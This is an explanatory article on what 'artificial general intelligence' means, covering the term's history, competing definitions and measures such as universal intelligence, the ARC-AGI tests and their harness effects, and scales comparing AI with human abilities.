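# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and whether such systems are grown rather than built

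## What the term AGI refers to and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad mental ability, usually measured against human ability. People who use the term agree on little more than that. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as a system that would match or exceed humans "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", but notes that definitions vary. Some writers focus on the jobs a system could take over, others on whether it could learn a job that nobody prepared it for. These differences matter in practice because several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated goal.

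### The history of the word

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described a two-month, ten-person study of how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. None of these aims limits a machine to one kind of task. McCarthy (2004) later wrote in lecture slides that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal", and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals appeared only in the 1970s.

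In the 1971 draft of his Turing lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy observed that much research had gone into programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems. He thought that work worthwhile, but asked for attention to "a general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". He wrote this 26 years before the first known use of "artificial general intelligence".

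That use came from Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who was writing about arms races. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, defines advanced artificial general intelligence as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud feared a war machine that could run itself, so he cared whether the systems could replace people in running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", so its original context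 is lost.

Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and the people who made the term popular had not heard of it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about projects aimed at powerful, broadly capable AI. As Goertzel tells it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Legg, give 2001 for the coinage and 2007 for the book. Since Goertzel's date for the coinage is approximate, 2001 is probably the better one.

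The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel and Pennachin objected to it because it implied that other AI was weak, which seemed a needlessly insulting way to describe a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue. They also objected because philosophers were already using "strong AI" for a different idea, which Goertzel summarizes as the hypothesis that a system behaving as if it has a mind actually has one. "General intelligence" recalled the "g factor" of psychology, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel was never very fond of the phrase. He points out that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

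The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, requires systems to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and to be able to solve varied complex problems and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers created them. Gubrud's definition requires a system to be able to do a person's job, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin's requires it to cope with what its makers did not prepare it for. Most later definitions develop one of these two ideas or Gubrud's initial comparison with the human brain.

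For some years the term was used mainly by a small community with a poor reputation. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for even talking about building thinking machines. He and a colleague, Bruce Klein, organized a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, largely at Klein's expense. There he realized how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions or even projects that they kept quiet about, he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became a yearly event.

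Goertzel kept these meetings deliberately neutral about method. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal too closely to particular ways of reaching it. In the introduction to a later collection, Wang and Goertzel also left the definition open, treating the precise meaning of AGI as one of the things the field existed to study. This worked for a few dozen researchers comparing approaches, but it became awkward once companies adopted the word. OpenAI wrote AGI into its 2018 charter, with a definition based on economically valuable work, and METR also lists Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that have said they intend to build it. By the time OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, the term had, in Musser's words, "steered trillions of dollars in investment".

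### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The community defined AGI partly by contrast with "narrow AI". In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used this term for programs that show intelligence in one specialized area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra. They thought most of the field was working on narrow AI, and granted that some of the programs were extremely successful. The word "narrow" is not an insult, since a narrow system can be the best in the world at what it does.

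Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The AGI pioneers expected AGI to lead to it, since they saw no reason for machine ability to stop at the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. The two ideas have partly merged in current usage. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the same article that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

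The breadth of a system, meaning the range of things it can do, can be treated separately from its level, meaning how well it does them. A chess program, for example, can keep getting better at chess without learning to do anything else. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text. Those models were barely articulate, but a user could ask them about almost anything. Goertzel had already made the same distinction more formally in a conference paper that defined "generality of intelligence" separately from its degree.

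Superintelligence is high in both breadth and ability. AGI is broad, but people dispute how capable it has to be. If breadth is enough, the early language models qualified, and Agüera y Arcas argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language". They fell far short if AGI also has to match a skilled adult at most of what it attempts. Real systems tend to be very strong in some abilities and very weak in others, so a single figure for a system's "level" leaves out most of what one would want to know about it.

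### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A model is a trained network of numbers that turns an input into an output. For a language model, the input is text, and often images or sound as well. By itself, the model cannot open a file, run a program or search the web. It needs a harness, the hand-written software around it that supplies memory, tools and a way to act. If the model's output is a request to run a calculation, the harness runs it, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The "AI system" people use is normally the model and harness together.

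Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for judging the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, rather than the bare model. Their reasons are that companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that a score for the bare model would not represent what users get. They concede that, oddly, the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on the harness, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent on being handed a calculator. Their choice seems right for finding out what AI can do in the world, but finding out what the training produced requires examining the model itself.

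A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams, which are also less reliable when the test-taker has seen the questions beforehand. A system's training data may include the benchmark questions or similar ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the questions in a very hard mathematics benchmark, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark's development and had access to its data. Because of such problems, Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and an independent party to audit the results. David Rein of METR told Science News that benchmark results allow reasonable comparisons between models but reveal little about their abilities in the real world.

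### What counts as a definition

"A definition of AGI" can mean a statement of what AGI is, a rule for measuring it, or a single test that a system passes or fails. Many arguments about AGI come from mixing these up.

METR defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Two people could accept this definition and still disagree about whether each existing system qualifies. To settle that, they need an operationalization, a rule that turns the definition into something they can measure. Burnell and colleagues propose one in which evaluators give a system tasks covering ten mental faculties, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

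Each step of such a rule settles something that the statement left open. For example, a sample of people with doctorates would have set a higher bar. How the results are combined matters just as much. A system that outperforms 95% of people on nine faculties and 5% on the tenth would seem to pass comfortably with its average of 86, but it would fail badly if judged by its weakest faculty. "Human-level" is compatible with both rules, so choosing between them requires a separate argument. Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results separate as a profile, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some things that most people can do.

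The best-known single test is the one Alan Turing described in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. In the 1971 draft, McCarthy took Turing to mean that passing was sufficient to show intelligence. Failing would show very little, since an intelligent machine might be bad at imitating a person. Other tests are better at revealing what a system lacks than at showing that it is generally intelligent. A puzzle that nearly every adult can solve may expose a gap in a system that fails it, but a system that solves it might be good at little else. The computer scientist Ben Recht made this complaint about ARC-AGI, a well-known set of visual puzzles, telling Science News that "there's nothing about ARC that's general."

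The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here because the language models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two years later, easily meets that standard. But Fortune (2026) reports that it scored only 57% on a scale based on ten domains of human mental ability, which was built by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The two assessments differ over what "general" requires, not over any fact about GPT-5.

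### Grown or built

All these definitions concern what a system can do, and most of them leave aside how it came to be able to do it. The Dartmouth proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". On that plan, people would first understand an ability and then write the program for it. Turing had suggested another route, a "child-program" that would reach adult intelligence by learning from its experience and from what people told it. McCarthy, who preferred logic, pointed out that if the logical approach reached human level, its builders would have learned how to represent the knowledge involved, whereas a learning system might get there without giving them that understanding. Today's leading models are produced by training, an automatic process that sets the numbers inside them, so many AI developers,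 and many of their critics, describe them as grown rather than built. Whether that description is a good one, and what it would imply for predicting and controlling such systems, is a separate question. It also bears on the definition of AGI, because if nobody specified a system's abilities one by one, the only way to find out whether the system is general is to test it.

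## Defining AGI as the ability to cope with new tasks

Pennachin and Goertzel wanted systems that could learn to solve problems their makers had not foreseen. Anyone measuring this ability has to decide which new problems count and what it means to do well at them. A 2007 proposal gives a formula that covers every problem a computer could pose, but nobody can compute it. A 2019 proposal measures how efficiently a system learns, and came with a set of puzzles for testing it. The best AI systems now solve nearly all of the puzzles, and they took only about six months to master the latest set.

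### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Legg had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel.) An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing is the environment and the money is the reward. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

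The agent's score combines its results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. The sum of the weighted rewards, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

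Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favored simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 as the next. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

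The formula separates narrow systems from general ones roughly as one would hope. IBM's Deep Blue collects a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation therefore scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would score. They thought a person might not score so highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

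### The choice of reference machine

A specialist can still beat a generalist, depending on how the environments are weighted. Suppose there are only three environments. The specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, while the generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | First machine | Second machine |
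|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | K = 1, weight 0.5 | K = 3, weight 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | K = 2, weight 0.25 | K = 1, weight 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | K = 3, weight 0.125 | K = 2, weight 0.25 |

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For example, a language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter call the computer that fixes the language the reference machine. On the first machine, the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375, so the specialist wins. On the second machine, environment A takes three bits to describe instead of one. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.4375, so the generalist now wins, although neither agent has changed.

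Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but each bit doubles or halves a weight in the formula, and in the example a two-bit change cut the specialist's score to a quarter. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

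Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved how large the effect can be. For any behavior a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that behavior scores as close to the maximum as one likes. For doing nothing, the machine gives a very large weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives no more reward. On other machines AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

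Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. Their proofs do not show that two reasonable-looking machines would disagree much about real AI systems. But ruling out the unnatural machines requires a principle for identifying natural ones, and Leike and Hutter knew of none that worked. Markus Müller had tried rating machines by how easily they could imitate each other, but the ratings never converged. Requiring a machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine still leaves the problem of choosing the standard.

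Critics also object to the preference for simple environments, whichever machine is used. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A dozen characters of text hold about 100 bits, and most tasks that people care about presumably need a longer description. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights.

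Even someone who accepted the weights could not work out a score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition. They compared intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although no finite set of tests can check for every pattern. If randomness were defined as passing certain tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. A tester could approximate universal intelligence by generating environments at random and weighting the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) described building a practical test as "not straightforward".

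### Skill-acquisition efficiency

A program can score highly in many environments without learning. Leike and Hutter note that one could do well on the universal measure just by storing the actions AIXI would take for a fixed number of initial steps. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet designed his definition to address this kind of problem. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

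Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. This efficiency depends on how much the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how different the new task was from anything it had met. Suppose two programs end up playing a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after a million. A test of final skill would give them the same score, but if they began with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

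Legg and Hutter's formula would also give the fast learner a higher score, because it collects more reward along the way, but the formula deducts nothing for what an agent knew at the start. They also declined to count computing resources, observing that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, the main character doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems right. Chollet's definition treats a surgeon's thirty years of expertise as a product of intelligence and gives no credit for the expertise itself.

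Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how simple shapes relate. Everyone gets the same few examples, and every puzzle is different. The design tries to hold prior knowledge and experience equal, so that differences in results reflect how efficiently the solver learns. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that "learning" here means inferring a rule within one puzzle, not learning that accumulates over weeks.

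Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

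Some of this skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suspects that companies trained their models on large numbers of them, whether deliberately or not. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct color for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned the colors or the name of the test. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the test series, also found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

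### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the foundation counts a system as AGI if it can learn whatever people can learn, just as efficiently. The games test this more directly because the player has to find out what to do. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to play or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and made them different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would be of limited use.

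The foundation tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. Around ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the outcome as "Humans score 100%", which means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person could. People finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to the full data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

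To score each level, the scorers divide the number of actions the median successful person needed by the number the AI system needed, then square the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. The score therefore reflects how much experience of the game a system needed, which is the quantity in Chollet's definition, and leaves out time and money.

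At the launch, every leading model scored under 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 runs by two newer models that also scored under 1%. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level with a wrong theory and then applied it to the next level, where it failed. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, beating the previous record of 7.8%.

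Then, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's settings, Astra at maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. That median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical participant. The foundation had expected people to need fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. People were still cheaper, at roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses, compared with about $340 per game for the 99.9% run, which cost $18,817 for 55 games.

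By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

### What the gap between the harnesses shows

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let a model retain. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using its earlier work. This mattered more than reasoning effort. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model.

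OpenAI had raised the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The paper explains that the standard harness at the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

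The foundation had reasons to distrust special harnesses. In an early trial, researchers at Duke University built one while working on three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further game. A score like 97.1% partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. In reply to OpenAI's July results, ARC Prize said it uses a standardized setup to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

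Unlike the Duke harness, OpenAI's settings contain no strategy for these games, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect lost memory, not an inability to work out the rules. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, so the provider's harness is probably the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

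The choice of harness can change which of two settings of the same model does better. In the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 35.2% for Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". In the provider's harness, "low" scored slightly higher, at 98.0% against 96.7%. The choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure can reverse a ranking in the same way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that changing the interface of an ARC-AGI-3 game, by altering its description or leaving out its images, creates a different environment even if the underlying task is the same.

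### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

The foundation said at the launch, and again in September, that mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite way to win, whereas many real problems have none of these features. The foundation's definition refers to any skill a human can acquire, and 135 games can sample only a few. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contains a complaint similar to Ben Recht's that nothing about ARC is general.

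Another reason for caution is that developers could raise scores by training on large numbers of imitation games, as the *ARC-AGI-3* paper warned. The private games make this harder but don't rule it out, and the scores don't show how much of the rise since March came from such practice. However, Astra's notes show it working out the mechanics of individual games. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and used it to track what it still had to do.

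The foundation is already planning harder tests, including ones for open-ended innovation. These plans don't amount to moving the goalposts, because it has always described the series as a way to find the remaining gap between AI and people. In April, ARC Prize presented the human results as evidence that AGI did not yet exist, because people could learn these games and AI systems could not. That argument no longer works. This removes one reason to deny that AGI has arrived, which is much weaker than having a reason to believe it has.

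### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Chollet and the foundation measure AI against people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that this is the wrong standard because human ability is not general. Evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and they feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. The paper's main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but programs that are not particularly difficult to write play far better, so on this view humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest.

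Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, therefore reject both earlier definitions. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They call universal intelligence infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This second criticism applies to a near-perfect universal score as a goal, but it does not show that the formula fails as a measure, since an agent can get a score without being good at everything.

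Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect specialized systems to reach it first, because a system that has to learn many unrelated tasks divides its resources, and training on one task can interfere with another. Results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some evidence against that expectation. A small network built for these games won a preview competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% on a hidden set. General-purpose models have since done far better, although on a different set of games.

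Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true. But the chess example concerns how well people do a task, not how many tasks they can learn. Carlsen learned chess with much the same kind of brain that other people use to learn medicine or plumbing. Echolocation, which the paper also mentions, is a better example of a task largely outside the human range.

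A more practical reply is that humans are the only comparison available. ARC Prize calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence". Speed of adaptation also needs a reference, since we can't tell whether learning a game in 50 moves is fast or slow without knowing how many moves others take. Superhuman adaptable intelligence still relies on a human comparison, because its definition requires a system to exceed humans at whatever humans can do.

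Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance is a useful reference early on, but think it will become a distraction as systems improve. They may be right about tests like ARC-AGI-3, where Astra already needs about half as many actions as the human baseline and the score can barely rise any further. For tasks that no human can do, though, testers would need another way to decide which ones matter. The paper includes only tasks with "utility" but doesn't define the word, so it doesn't settle which environments to use, a problem that Legg and Hutter's formula also had.

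## Defining AGI by comparison with human mental abilities

Most attempts to make AGI measurable compare AI with people, which Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop doing. These attempts break human mental ability into parts, test an AI system on each part and compare the results with what people can do. On the best-known scale of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Combining the same results in other ways gives scores from 0% to 65%, so the score depends heavily on the method used.

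### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine earlier definitions and concludes that a system needs both breadth and ability to count as AGI. It proposes a grid rather than a single threshold. The rows show performance, measured by the percentage of people a system outperforms. The two columns show scope: "narrow" for a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and "general" for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

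| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Paying people online to do the task |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
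| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

From level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was weaker at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI".

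The grid shows why some people could say AGI had arrived while others thought it was far off. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1 and OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, at level 4. They think most older definitions correspond to level 2. They also keep a system's level separate from how much independence its users give it, so a company could still have a person approve everything an Expert system does.

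The paper contains no tests and doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent but still generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels remain tied to DeepMind. Without an agreed set of tasks, nobody can settle whether a current model is Competent or Expert.

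Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". AlphaGo plays one board game, while a Waymo car has to read the road, plan a route and obey traffic rules, yet both would fall in the narrow column. The paper's scale has six steps, from G.0 for a system that can do nothing to G.5 for one that can do every human mental task. AlphaGo gets G.1 and Waymo G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get G.3 because they work in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the finer scale because a system that works in many fields can cause problems in many fields, which matters to regulators.

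They are right about the columns, although Morris and colleagues do define generality as a range of tasks, which could be of any size. The finer scale still doesn't solve the problem of counting, because a system reaches G.4 when it can operate in "the majority of human cognitive task domains", and whether it can depends on how someone divides mental work into domains.

### Matching a well-educated adult

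Psychologists have spent more than a century dividing human mental ability into parts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory from the results of people who took many different tests. Where scores on a group of tests tended to rise and fall together from person to person, they inferred a shared ability. The theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

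One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and made ten abilities out of the rest. Each is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI. The table shows the score for each ability as a percentage of its maximum, so the total is the average of the column.

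| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
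| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

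Each ability is divided into narrower parts that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for inferring rules from examples, and none for adapting to a rule it could learn only from feedback. Its auditory score came entirely from transcribing speech and the quality of its own voice, with no points for rhythm or music.

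Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in words and let graders choose the best tests available. A company therefore can't raise its system's score just by training on a fixed list of questions, but two graders might give the same system different scores.

GPT-5 was excellent at things that people write about a great deal, but it had no lasting memory of its own conversations. This combination of great strength in some abilities and great weakness in others is called "jaggedness". Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to disguise a weakness. For example, a model that can take in all of a project's files at once seems to remember the project, but it has to read the files again the next day.

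The scores are from October 2025, and nobody appears to have published a score for a later model on the same scale. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used those figures in November. Current models would probably score higher. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, though this isn't evidence about long-term memory.

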